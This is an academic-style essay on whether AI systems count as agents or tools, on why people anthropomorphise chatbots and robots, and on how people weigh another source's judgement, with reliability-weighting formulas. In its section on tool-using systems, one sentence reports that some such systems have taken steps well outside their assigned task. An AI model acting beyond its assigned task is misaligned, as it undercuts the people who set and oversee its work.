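"Other people's knowledge" is harder to apply to one of their own examples. They suppose that a language model explains, plausibly and in detail, how to apply China's "dual circulation" economic strategy to the manufacture of ball bearings, although senior officials have never written any guidance on it. Officials knew the strategy and engineers knew about ball bearings, but perhaps nobody knew the answer. A library could not supply this explanation, because nobody had written it. The comparison with markets helps somewhat, because a price also combines what many people know into something that none of them knew. However, buyers and sellers lose money if they get a price wrong, and nothing comparable corrects the model's explanation. It extends what people knew only if it is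 right, and otherwise just sounds like something an official might have written.

### Tools, and more than tools

The historian Yuval Harari has claimed that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025) disagrees in *AI is not an agent*. She adopts a definition of agents as beings that act with forethought and intention, and that regulate and reflect on what they do. She argues that current machines can do none of this. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, arguing that collaboration requires partners of similar status who can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility.

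Margaryan wants people to keep control of AI and use it for their own purposes. She sees a risk that machines will take over more of people's role even when everyone means well. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider imagined people setting the goals while computers did the routine work, but he admitted that the people might end up serving the machines.

Margaryan claims that AI systems lack agency and that people should stay in charge of them, but the second claim doesn't depend on the first. A shepherd should stay in charge of his dog, which is an agent by most standards. Calling something a tool also doesn't keep it under control. Margaryan insists on the word "tool" because the way people talk about AI affects how they design and regulate it. That is probably true, and it is a reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence about what the systems are.

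Her argument is more convincing where she follows the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who holds that the agency people hand over to machines really goes to those who design and control them. If a car assistant doesn't mention small animals, somebody at the manufacturer probably decided that it shouldn't. A driver who thinks of the assistant as a colleague with its own opinions may never ask who made that decision.

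Longin places AI advisers between tools and humans. He compares systems by how much processing they do independently and how independent their goals are. A robot vacuum cleaner is close to a tool, because its developers dictate how it processes the little information it gathers. A game-playing program that develops its own strategies is less like a tool. He concludes that we need a notion of agency that allows for degrees.

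Longin illustrates the most basic grade of agency with a robot imagined by the philosopher Philip Pettit. It moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape, puts them in a bucket, and keeps moving if it finds none. Agency is of a higher grade when a system can adapt how it pursues a goal to different surroundings, within rules. It is higher still when the system is sensitive to other people and their norms, as human drivers are when they give way to children. Longin compares these grades to how the law treats growing up. In Germany, as he describes it, children under 14 bear no criminal liability, those from 14 to 17 are partly responsible, and adults are fully responsible.

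Longin concedes that none of the accounts he reviews fully separates AI systems from tools. His middle category is very wide, since toddlers and sheepdogs also fall between tools and adult humans. The category does block the common but mistaken inference that a system without a human mind must be like a hammer. But a driver who learns that his assistant is "more than a tool" still doesn't know whether it pursues a goal or only processes a lot of data.

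### Part of the user's own mind?

The philosopher Jörg Noller thinks it is a mistake to choose between agent and tool. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, starts from Don Ihde's list of ways people relate to technology. Glasses become part of how we see, a thermometer gives a number we have to interpret, we encounter some machines as something other than ourselves, and others run in the background. Noller thinks AI fits none of these. People's purposes are already in the language a model learns from, and users apply the results to their own purposes. He calls this an extension relation, in which the system becomes part of human action. In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) applies the idea to language models, which he says take part in people's thinking through dialogue.

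The view draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs. They pointed to four features of the case: Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he trusts them automatically, and they are there because he consciously accepted them in the past. They were less sure that the last feature is necessary.

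A chatbot on a phone can have the first two features for someone who uses it all day. The third, automatic trust, is harder to meet. Otto can rely on the address because it stays as he wrote it, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow and sometimes makes answers up. Careful users check its answers instead of trusting them automatically, so the people who check least meet this condition most easily. That is a problem for anyone who thinks of extension as an improvement. Most answers also lack the fourth feature, because the user has never seen them before. A system that only retrieved the user's own notes would be much closer to Otto's notebook.

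A warning about an obstacle is also new information, so the car assistant is a poor candidate for part of the driver's memory, but it might extend his senses. Longin discusses AI devices that clean up a sensory signal, or pick out features such as objects, before anything reaches the person. He concludes that they extend perception in ways that devices without AI cannot. A steering wheel that vibrated on the side of the obstacle would be a fairly good case of extended perception if, after a year, the driver responded to it as directly as he does to a noise. A spoken sentence is a weaker case, because he has to understand it and decide whether to believe it.

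Noller reports Haraldsen's objection that many digital systems serve a company's interests, which may conflict with the user's. The firm that made Otto's notebook has no interest in which museum he visits, but a chatbot's owner might. If we count the chatbot as part of the user's mind, we may overlook that somebody else can change it.

Even where the extended view is right, it doesn't settle whether today's AI systems are agents. Otto with his notebook is an agent, but the notebook alone isn't. To find out whether an AI system is like the notebook in this respect, we have to look at what it does when the person is absent.

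### Systems that plan and use tools

More and more AI systems do a lot of their work without human supervision. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an "agentic turn" in the industry. Companies that used to present language models as knowledgeable now sell systems that build things. These systems are supposed to plan, write and run code, and take many steps across several applications.

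The usual design is a loop. A program gives a language model a task and a list of commands it can use, such as searching files or running code. The model produces text. If the text contains a command, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text so far, and runs the model again. This continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit.

Suppose someone asks such a system to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. It searches the code, finds a likely cause, changes a line and runs the shop's tests. When a test fails, the error message is added to the text the system reads, and the system undoes the change and looks elsewhere. Some systems can now work like this for hours without help.

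How often the system could have gone wrong and how often it recovered are better evidence of agency than running for hours, which proves little by itself because a dishwasher does it too. Every failed test is a point where a fixed sequence of steps would have broken down. If the system still ends up with a working shop, the simplest way to predict what it does next is often to ask what would help fix the double charges. Dennett's intentional stance relies on this kind of evidence. The system would also do reasonably well on the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. If engineers changed the effect of one of its commands, it could often notice the change from the results and use a different command.

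It also seems to meet the conditions that Christian List and Philip Pettit set for groups such as companies. Longin reports that these are states that represent how things are, states that represent how things should be, and a capacity to step in when the two don't match. In the shop example, the test results represent how things are, the instruction to stop the double charges represents how things should be, and the next command is the intervention. Unlike a catalogue, some systems have even taken steps well outside the task that people assigned them.

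In a newsletter reposted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell grants that the models have improved since the article in *Science*, but still holds that they are cultural technologies. Shalizi, who shares this view, denies that they plan or reason at all. He argues that a model prompted to "be an agent" will produce text resembling what people write after describing an agent, but that the prompt doesn't make it one.

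Shalizi's reply is a good one as long as people only read the text. A story about a man ordering a pizza doesn't bring a pizza, but a tool-using system carries out some of its text as commands, so text of the kind an agent would produce can order a real one. Having effects is not enough for agency, though. A parrot in a house with voice-controlled lights may switch them off by repeating a phrase, without caring whether they are on or off. We would think it wanted them off if they stayed on and it tried another phrase, then flew over and pecked the switch. The reply works against systems that behave like the first parrot, but at their best, tool-using systems behave more like the second.

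Critics also object to inferring "it is not an agent" from "it is only statistics". Noller cites Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who call it the "Redescription Fallacy" to dismiss neural networks as collections of statistical calculations. One could dismiss a brain in the same way by describing it as a collection of cells exchanging chemicals. The objection applies to Shalizi's claim that prompting is just sampling, if he means it to settle whether the model is an agent. It doesn't apply to the claim about the cover letter, which concerns where the model's content comes from and would be true even if the model were an agent.

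Shalizi's description of training is also incomplete for many current models, as he partly acknowledges. He notes that training on people's ratings of outputs aims at a different distribution from the original texts'. Developers can also reward results, such as code that passes its tests. The more they do this, the less one can infer about a model from its having begun as an imitation of human writing.

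Farrell and Shalizi have another reply, which seems stronger because evidence could support it. They point out that a computer optimises a model's parameters during training, but the finished model is not an optimiser. They also cite 2026 work by Hägele and colleagues for the claim that language models become more of a "hot mess" the longer they reason, and that making them larger doesn't readily fix this. If so, a goal should explain less and less of what a system does as a task goes on.

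One could check this by collecting failures from long tasks. Treating the system as an agent helps to explain them if most look like poor attempts at the assigned goal or consistent attempts at some other goal, but not if they show no consistent aim. But a system that finishes a difficult task after hours of work must have stayed roughly on course for most of that time. Orseau and colleagues' triangle also wandered, and explaining how it reached the blue balloon still required assuming it had a goal.

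### The model, the chatbot and the tool-using system

The two sides are often talking about different things. Farrell and colleagues make claims about large models, which they explicitly contrast with "more agentive systems". People who consider AI systems agents usually mean a whole system that acts. The same trained model can be part of a chatbot and part of a system that repairs online shops, so it helps to judge the model, the chatbot and the repair system separately.

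A trained model is a large file of numbers, with a procedure for turning a text into probabilities for the next word. It does nothing until someone runs it. The comparison with a library fits best here, and the file would count as an agent under hardly any of the accounts of agency. Shalizi denies that language models have even the sort of goal a thermostat has. He offers one exception, which he doesn't take very seriously. If a model ran forever, its prompt would gradually stop affecting its output, which would settle into a stable distribution of text. One could call that the model's goal, but he remarks that this is not what people have in mind.

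A chatbot adds a program that stores the conversation and feeds it back to the model with each new message. Its developers have usually also trained the model to answer like a helpful assistant. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit, invented characters through whom people have always passed on what they know. The comparison fits rather well, because a plain chatbot affects the world only through what its readers do, and it doesn't follow up if the user never writes back. But training on people's ratings pushes its answers towards whatever the raters liked. A plain chatbot is reasonably called a borderline case, and Margaryan's tool view gives sensible advice about it, because the user still decides what to do with each answer.

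A tool-using system adds the loop, so that results in the world affect what happens next. Someone can accept everything Shalizi says about the model and still hold that this larger system has a goal. One of Shalizi's own stories helps show why. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. So Simon gave his wife, his three children and some graduate students each a card with the rules for one part of the program. Together they proved the theorems, although none of them had to know how the proof would go. A system can do something that none of its parts does, so the model's lack of goals doesn't show that a system built around it has none.

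Separating the three cases resolves much of the dispute, but some will remain because people who agree on what a system did can still apply different standards for agency. The person who reported the double charges set the system's goal, and the system worked out only the steps. That is enough for Pettit's basic agency, but not for Margaryan, who requires reflection, or for Barandiaran and colleagues, who require a system's norms to come from its own need to keep itself going. Farrell and colleagues stress the ability to design new goals, and finding new steps towards someone else's goal may or may not count as that.

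The system can be both an agent and a way of reaching other people's knowledge, as a librarian is. Much of its information about repairing code comes from programmers who answered each other's questions online. But it learned that the test had failed by running the test, and no one had written that result down beforehand.

The same is true in the car. When the assistant announces an obstacle forty metres ahead, the information comes from the cameras, and the cultural-technology view explains little beyond the wording. If the driver asks what to do when the brakes feel soft, and a language model supplies the answer, he is probably hearing a blend of what mechanics and other drivers have written, which may or may not fit his car. Both answers come in the same voice, but to judge the first he needs to know how well the cameras work in the dark, while he would do better to check the second in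 the manual.

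## What leads people to see a machine as an agent?

A driver may know that the assistant's warnings come from cameras and its advice about soft brakes comes from other people's writing, and still hear both as coming from one speaker. Psychologists have mostly studied what makes something seem like an agent, and their experiments show that it can take very little for people to see something as an agent, even when they know it is a machine.

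### Movement, aims and timing

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described it mainly in geometric terms. Nearly all the others described the shapes as people, often telling a story in which the large triangle bullied the other two.

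The shapes had no faces or limbs, so their movement must have suggested the story. But that movement combined several cues, since the shapes started and turned by themselves, chased one another and reacted to one another. Later experiments tried to separate these cues.

Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman (2000) tested self-propelled motion by showing adults a single small shape crossing an empty screen. Partway across, the shape changed speed and direction. People rated it as more alive when the changes were larger. Nothing on the screen could have pushed the shape, so the change seemed to come from the shape itself.

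György Gergely and colleagues (1995) studied how infants respond to the pursuit of a goal. They showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle, repeating this until the infants lost interest. Then they took the barrier away, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. A second group, for whom the barrier had never been in the way and the jump had always been unnecessary, showed no such difference. The first group apparently expected the circle to reach its goal by the most efficient route, which is roughly how people predict behaviour when they take what Dennett calls the intentional stance.

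Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey (1998) showed one-year-olds a small furry object unlike any animal they knew. The object had a face for some infants but not for others. For some, it beeped when they babbled and flashed when they moved, while for others it beeped and flashed at times unrelated to what they did. When the object then turned to one side, infants looked in that direction only if it had a face or had responded to them.

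These findings show that the infants had different expectations of things that moved or responded in these ways, but not that they credited the circle with a wish or the furry object with a point of view. The cues also don't always lead people to see an agent. A bumper sensor's tone changes as the driver reverses, yet few people think of the sensor as an agent, presumably because the distance to the wall explains the tone so well. A chatbot responds to each message with something new that fits it, which is much closer to what the furry object did.

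### Agency and experience

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked people online to compare the mental capacities of 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, the respondent and a robot called Kismet. The answers varied along two main dimensions. *Experience* covers the capacity to feel things such as hunger, pain and fear. *Agency* covers capacities such as self-control, memory and morality. People placed the baby high on experience and low on agency, and God the other way round. They placed Kismet low on experience and in the middle on agency.

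This is agency in a richer sense than the pursuit of goals, since a bacterium pursues food without morality or self-control.

Clark and Fischer (2023) point out in *On depicting social agents* that the respondents, who had never met Kismet, read a paragraph in which Kismet observes people's social signals and "delivers his own signals back". Anyone who accepted that description had already accepted that Kismet was some kind of agent. Clark and Fischer think, probably correctly, that the ratings would have changed if the question had been about Kismet's machinery.

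Studies of other systems, however, have found a similar pattern. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a study in which people rated eight real AI systems, including the voice assistant Alexa and the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba. They gave every system more agency than a human fetus but less than a frog, and less experience than the fetus. In another study, people rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience.

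A driver with this typical view would believe that the assistant had noticed an obstacle, but not that it was afraid. He would believe both of a passenger, and he would take her shout seriously partly because she was afraid.

### Three explanations of social responses

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people respond socially to machines out of habit. When a machine uses words, has a voice or takes turns, people apply the rules they learned from dealing with one another, without considering whether those rules fit. In one experiment, a computer taught people facts in a male or a female voice. Those who heard the male voice later said that the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice said the reverse. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, report that people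 in other early studies rated a computer's performance more highly in its presence than in its absence, as they might a colleague's.

On this view, people don't need to believe anything odd about a machine to see it as an agent. Alberts and colleagues mention shoppers who felt publicly shamed by a self-checkout when they failed to scan something properly, although they knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant any offence. But a cue such as a greeting is not enough alone. According to Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, theories of this kind also require that people perceive the machine as the source of a message and not just as a channel for it, which would explain why people don't thank a phone for what a friend says over it.

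Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) asked why some people see a mind where others don't. They proposed three factors, which *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) summarises. The first is that people use what they know about humans to interpret something unfamiliar. They do this more when they need to explain or control something unpredictable, and when they want company. So a driver should be more likely to treat the assistant as a person if he doesn't know how it works, if it brakes unexpectedly, or if he has been driving alone for six hours.

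In a 2008 study by Epley and colleagues, people rated how far five gadgets had intentions, free will, emotions and "a mind of their own". The gadgets included an alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get up, and a pillow that gives hugs. Lonelier people tended to give higher ratings. Clark and Fischer object that people must have meant these answers as metaphors, and would have said no if asked whether the pillow literally had free will. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why lonelier people gave higher ratings. Perhaps loneliness makes people readier to use such metaphors. Epley and colleagues' theory would then partly explain when people talk this way, but it would be wrong about what they believe.

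Clark and Fischer (2023) offer the third explanation in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. They start with a scene in which a wheeled robot called Smooth brought water to three Danish adults. One of them, Beth, took a glass. When Smooth said "Cheers!", she lifted the glass, said "Cheers" and laughed, although the robot had no arms to raise a glass. She then tilted her head towards a friend and spoke to him in Danish, a language the robot had not used. She would hardly have done that in front of a person who had just served her. The two men with her never spoke to the robot.

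Clark and Fischer argue that people treat a social robot as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy. They distinguish three things: the physical object, made of metal and plastic; the same object taken as a depiction, in which some features count and others don't; and the character it depicts, which people imagine to be in the room with them. Beth toasted the character and ignored the missing arms, as an audience ignores the ventriloquist's moving lips. A moment later she was looking at a machine and discussing it with her friends. Clark and Fischer also class voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as depictions, so their account would cover the assistant in the car.

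It also makes sense of some puzzling answers from children. In a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Almost all accepted its offer of a handshake and a hug. Afterwards, 60% said Robovie had feelings, and 89% said a person could sell it. If "Robovie" can mean either the character or the machine, a child can give both answers without contradiction. However, 38% would not commit to whether Robovie was alive, and some said it was in between. This suggests that at least some were unsure what Robovie was, not just whether the question was about the character or the machine.

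### Do people really think they are pretending?

In commentaries published with Clark and Fischer's article, several critics objected that people treat robots as real social agents and not as "mere" depictions. Guido Orgs and Emily Cross argued that Smooth really did hand Beth a glass of water, so the interaction was genuine. Others pointed out that people's emotions towards robots are real.

In reply, Clark and Fischer write that calling a depiction "mere" ignores its content, as calling *King Lear* a mere play would. Viewers of a sad film really cry, even though they know the characters are invented. People can also get real information from a depicted character, such as a robot concierge that tells a woman where to find the bathroom. This answers the point about emotions and, mostly, the point about the water.

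Clark and Fischer are less convincing on whether people see robots as real agents. They reply that if people "see" a robot "as" a real agent, it cannot be one, so it must depict one. But someone who mistakes a shop mannequin for an assistant and asks it for help sees it as a real person too, without pretending. Malle and Zhao (2023) complain that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. The difference matters because the mannequin is a depiction whether or not the customer has noticed.

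Another objection is that people respond socially to things that don't depict anyone. A driver whose engine won't start may beg the car or scold it. Clark and Fischer answer that this isn't a social interaction, because the car does nothing and the two don't coordinate. That seems right, but it limits the theory to how people treat things designed as characters. One of the other explanations has to account for the driver's begging.

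The infant experiments raise a similar difficulty. Clark and Fischer report that children begin to use performed depictions at about 18 months, but the infants who followed the furry object's turn were about a year old. If they were too young to understand a depiction, then the basic response to a responsive object doesn't require that understanding, though adults may well add pretence to it.

Byron Reeves, who developed the habit view with Nass, objected that many responses are too fast and automatic to be pretence. Clark and Fischer largely accept that such responses occur, and compare them to a cinema audience's stomachs lurching when the camera flies over a ridge. They think these reactions make the depicted scene more absorbing. Habit and depiction can therefore both contribute to a person's responses in the same conversation, and the disagreement is about how much each explains.

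### "It is only a tool"

A driver might say that his assistant is only a tool, and then thank it for finding a parking space. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people thank navigation systems.

Nass and Moon would see no conflict between his thanks and his opinion about tools. The assistant addressed him politely in a sentence, and he replied as he would to anyone, without drawing on that opinion. They should therefore expect his thanks to depend on the assistant's cues. If it showed an arrow on the screen instead of speaking, he would probably stop thanking it, even though his opinion hadn't changed.

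Epley and colleagues would say that he still draws on what he knows about people, even though he corrects himself when he thinks about it. Their theory predicts that he will thank the assistant more on lonely drives and when he can't tell what it will do next. Because they trace both thanking the assistant and the way people talk about it to the same tendency, they should also expect people who insist it is a tool to thank it somewhat less often than others do.

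Clark and Fischer would say that his remark was about the machine and that his thanks were for the character. They should expect him to switch between machine and character within seconds, as Beth did. If the assistant froze mid-word, he would stop seeing a character and look for the reset button.

All three explanations allow for the thank-you, so it doesn't favour any of them. It would be more useful to know whether he still says it with a different cue, when he is lonelier or after a breakdown. He may simply be setting an example for the children in the back. With a language model, courtesy may even be practical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of English, Chinese and Japanese tasks in which rude prompts tended to make several models perform worse. That could be a reason to say "please", but it hardly explains saying "thank you" after the car is parked.

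Behaviour that takes some effort is harder to dismiss as habit, but it can be ambiguous too. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him build ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Kirk and colleagues cite this as a sign of how readily people become attached to simple programs. Her request was deliberate and doesn't look much like an automatic habit, but she may only have wanted privacy from Weizenbaum, as someone writing a diary would.

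### Is fluent text enough?

ELIZA had no face or voice, only text, and today's chatbots write far better. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested how much a chatbot's writing style makes it seem humanlike, compared with its picture and name. They had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or a bot number, and wrote in either a friendly, chatty style or a procedural one. People then rated how humanlike it was on a seven-point scale.

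| Cue | Humanlike version | Machinelike version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 |
| Photo | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 |

The chatbot's style had the largest effect on ratings, and its name had almost none. The style condition also included dots that appeared while the chatbot was "thinking", so the effect may not have come from the words alone. All the effects were small. The eight versions of the chatbot together accounted for less than 2% of the variation in ratings, and people who saw the same version disagreed widely about how human it seemed. This seems to support Epley and colleagues' interest in differences between people.

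The word "I" alone doesn't account for the effect of style. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Cohn and colleagues replaced "the system" with "I", people did not anthropomorphise the system more overall. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) distinguishes surface markers such as "I", "maybe" and "please" from more complex behaviour, such as giving reasons and managing turns in a conversation.

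Users themselves mention how a chatbot converses. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. They knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions stopped it from pretending to be human. Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. Asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their perspective and 23% how fast it replied. These are largely about responding to the other person in a fitting way and at the right time, as the furry object did with its beeps.

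In a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner. In one version, they instructed it to be warm and empathetic, ask follow-up questions and adapt to the user, but left its name, picture and timing unchanged. This raised its rating for humanlikeness by 0.18 points. Adding a human name, a human emoji, informal language and variable response speed brought the increase to 0.39 points. Participants did not rate the fully humanlike version as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious than the plain one.

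All of these comparisons are between chatbots, so they show the effect of a writing style but not of writing itself. The ChatGPT study described in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* comes closer to showing the effect of writing itself. People rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading three short prompts with its replies. Reading text was enough to raise the ratings, although people also learned from the replies what ChatGPT could do.

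In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people a translation page with no conversation, persona, voice or avatar. The page appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back, and people compared the result with the original. Some saw a version made as easy to read as possible, and others saw one that a researcher had revised to keep more of the content. With simple stories, people who saw the more faithful version rated the system higher on understanding, anticipating and planning. With difficult philosophical prose, these ratings did not differ reliably between the two versions.

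So text can change how much agency people attribute to a system when they have almost nothing else to judge it by. But the more readable version did not get the higher ratings, which suggests that readability alone is not enough. These results are tentative because Mao and colleagues collected the data for the two versions in separate periods instead of assigning people to them at random. Also, one of their questions was how well the system could "plan and choose the best translation options available", and someone might give a high score just because the translation was good.

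A stricter test would hold the information constant and change only its form. Half the drivers could see the words "Obstacle, forty metres" on the dashboard and half a symbol with a number, based on the same cameras and shown at the same moment. If the first group attributed more agency to the system, the wording would be the cause. A voice would probably increase the effect, since Kirk and colleagues report that people more often anthropomorphise models that use speech as well as text.

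### What people say and what they do

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, 75% of people rated the chatbot as conscious on a scale, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not. Those who rated it as conscious may have believed it was. They may also have taken "conscious" to mean something like "alert", or picked a point on the scale because the question required one. The 75% figure may therefore not be a reliable measure of what users believe.

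People's unprompted remarks can also mislead. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) measured how often simulated users, played by language models, wrote as if an assistant had a mind. It warns that real people can attribute a mind to a system without saying so, or talk as if it had one without believing it. For example, someone may say "It thinks I want the motorway" only because that is the shortest way to describe what the navigation system is doing.

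Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people ascribe to one another and to machines in particular situations, not a property that a system has more or less of. They cite a study in which some users saw a chatbot as an agent and others didn't. This approach is sensible for studying users, but the infants are a problem for it as an account of agency. They expected a circle on a screen to take the shortest route to a goal, although the circle had no goal.

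How a driver interprets the assistant's silence may best reveal whether he sees it as an agent. If he sees a cyclist ahead, hears no warning and concludes that the assistant must know he has seen her, he is reasoning about the assistant as he would about a passenger, even if he calls it a tool.

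## How do people combine another's judgement with their own?

A driver who thinks an obstacle is 100 metres away, then learns that another source estimates 140, has to decide how much to revise his estimate. The right amount depends partly on how large the driver's and the source's errors tend to be and whether they tend to make the same errors, and this part is the same whether the source is a passenger or a sensor. But people also respond to characteristics that only another agent has, such as motives, and they often revise their estimates too much or too little.

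### Weighting by reliability

The *standard deviation* of an estimate describes the typical size of its error. If errors follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the truth. Suppose the driver's standard deviation is 20 metres and the source's is 10. Suppose also that neither tends to guess too near or too far, and that their errors are independent, so that one's error reveals nothing about the other's. The most accurate weighted average is then:

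w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined estimate = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

The driver's estimate is x₁, with standard deviation σ₁, and the source's estimate is x₂, with standard deviation σ₂. Since 1/20² is 0.0025 and 1/10² is 0.01, the driver's estimate gets a weight of 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.2. The best estimate is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 140, which is 132 metres. Its standard deviation is about 8.9, slightly lower than the source's 10, so the driver's less precise estimate is still worth including.

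### When errors are shared

Independence often fails. Fog may lead the driver and the passenger to misjudge distances in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always go together, the driver's weight becomes:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 100 − 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 0, so the driver should drop his own estimate and use the source's 140 metres. His estimate would be useful if he had no other, but it adds nothing to the source's.

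At higher correlations the driver's weight is negative. At 0.8 it is −1/3, and the best estimate is about 153 metres, further than either of them thought. If both estimates err in the same direction and the driver's errs more, his guess of 100 against the other's 140 suggests that both are too short. In practice nobody knows the correlation well enough to rely on this.

Shared errors also limit how much a driver can learn by asking more people. If two estimates each have a standard deviation of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has a standard deviation of σ√((1 + ρ)/2). When σ is 10, this is about 7.1 if the errors are independent, but about 9.7 if their correlation is 0.9. Averaging a hundred estimates with that correlation would only reduce the standard deviation to about 9.5, which is worse than averaging two independent ones.

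### Confidence as a signal

People combine information from their own senses, such as sight and touch, roughly as the reliability rule prescribes. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked in *Optimally interacting minds* whether two people can do the same with what each of them sees.

In the experiment, pairs of people saw two very brief displays, each with six striped patches in a ring. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately judged whether that patch was in the first or the second display. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, and then both learned which answer was correct.

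The experiment compared four accounts of what partners tell each other. In the first, they share only their choices and settle disagreements effectively at random. In the second, they learn from the results who is better and follow that person. In the third, they share how confident they are on each occasion. In the fourth, they share both what they saw and how reliable it was, which would amount to the reliability rule.

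Each account predicts the pair's sensitivity to differences in contrast from the partners' individual sensitivities, s₁ and s₂. The prediction is (s₁ + s₂)/2 for the coin flip, the larger of s₁ and s₂ for following the better partner, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 for sharing confidence, and √(s₁² + s₂²) for sharing everything. The table shows these predictions for three kinds of pair, scaled so that 1.00 is the sensitivity of the better partner alone.

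| Weaker partner's sensitivity, relative to the better one's | Coin flip | Follow the better partner | Share confidence | Share everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Half | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| A quarter | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

Among 15 pairs with similar eyesight for the task, partners did better together than the better one did alone. This ruled out the possibilities that they settled disagreements by coin flip or followed the better partner. Bahrami and colleagues then secretly made the displays noisier for one partner or the other. The benefit disappeared when partners were unequal, and most pairs in which one partner was less than about 40% as sensitive as the other did worse than the better partner alone. These results are what we would expect if partners shared their confidence rather than all the information they had.

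The confidence formula follows if each partner reports how clearly the target stood out from their own visual noise, and the pair gives the two reports equal weight. A person with poor eyesight then has as much influence on the pair's decision as a person with good eyesight who feels equally sure.

Two further experiments separated the effect of talking from the effect of learning the results. When partners could see each other's choices but not discuss them, pairs did no better than their better member, even though they learned the correct answer every time. When partners could talk but never learned the answer, pairs still did better than their better member. Both experiments were small, with 11 to 15 pairs each, and Bahrami and colleagues could not rule out that partners shared all their information and then used it badly. But the gain is hard to explain unless partners conveyed something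 about how sure they were.

The confidence heuristic means judging a source by how confident it sounds. *Does interaction matter?* describes a finding that it can work even when partners never meet, since always taking the more confident of two answers can be more accurate than either person. However, the heuristic only works when confidence goes with accuracy. For example, most people who are wrong about the capital of Australia are probably quite sure that it is Sydney. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports work by Asher Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence where it was misleading, and did worse together than alone.

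It also matters whether "fairly sure" means the same to both partners. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* points out that the same words or number can stand for very different degrees of uncertainty from one person to another. Pairs can partly correct this. Fusaroli and colleagues found that partners whose ways of expressing confidence became more alike gained more accuracy. A driver who has made many trips with the same passenger has had the chance to learn how sure she usually is when she says "careful!"

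Seeing another person's judgement can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Confidence over competence* (Schneider, Calapai and colleagues, 2025), people used a joystick to follow the direction of a cloud of moving dots. Pushing the stick further narrowed their cursor, which made targets harder to hit but worth more, so it served as a bet on being right. When people could see a partner's cursor, most of them bet more, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Partners also became more alike in accuracy, as the weaker one improved and the better one got worse.

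### Competence, motives and independence

Weighting a person's judgement by her confidence is a *social integration rule*, a way of weighing information that depends on its coming from another agent. Other such rules concern her competence, her motives and whether she reached her view independently. Much of this fits into the reliability formulas, because these are all reasons to change an estimate of how large her errors are, in which direction they are biased, or how strongly they are correlated with one's own.

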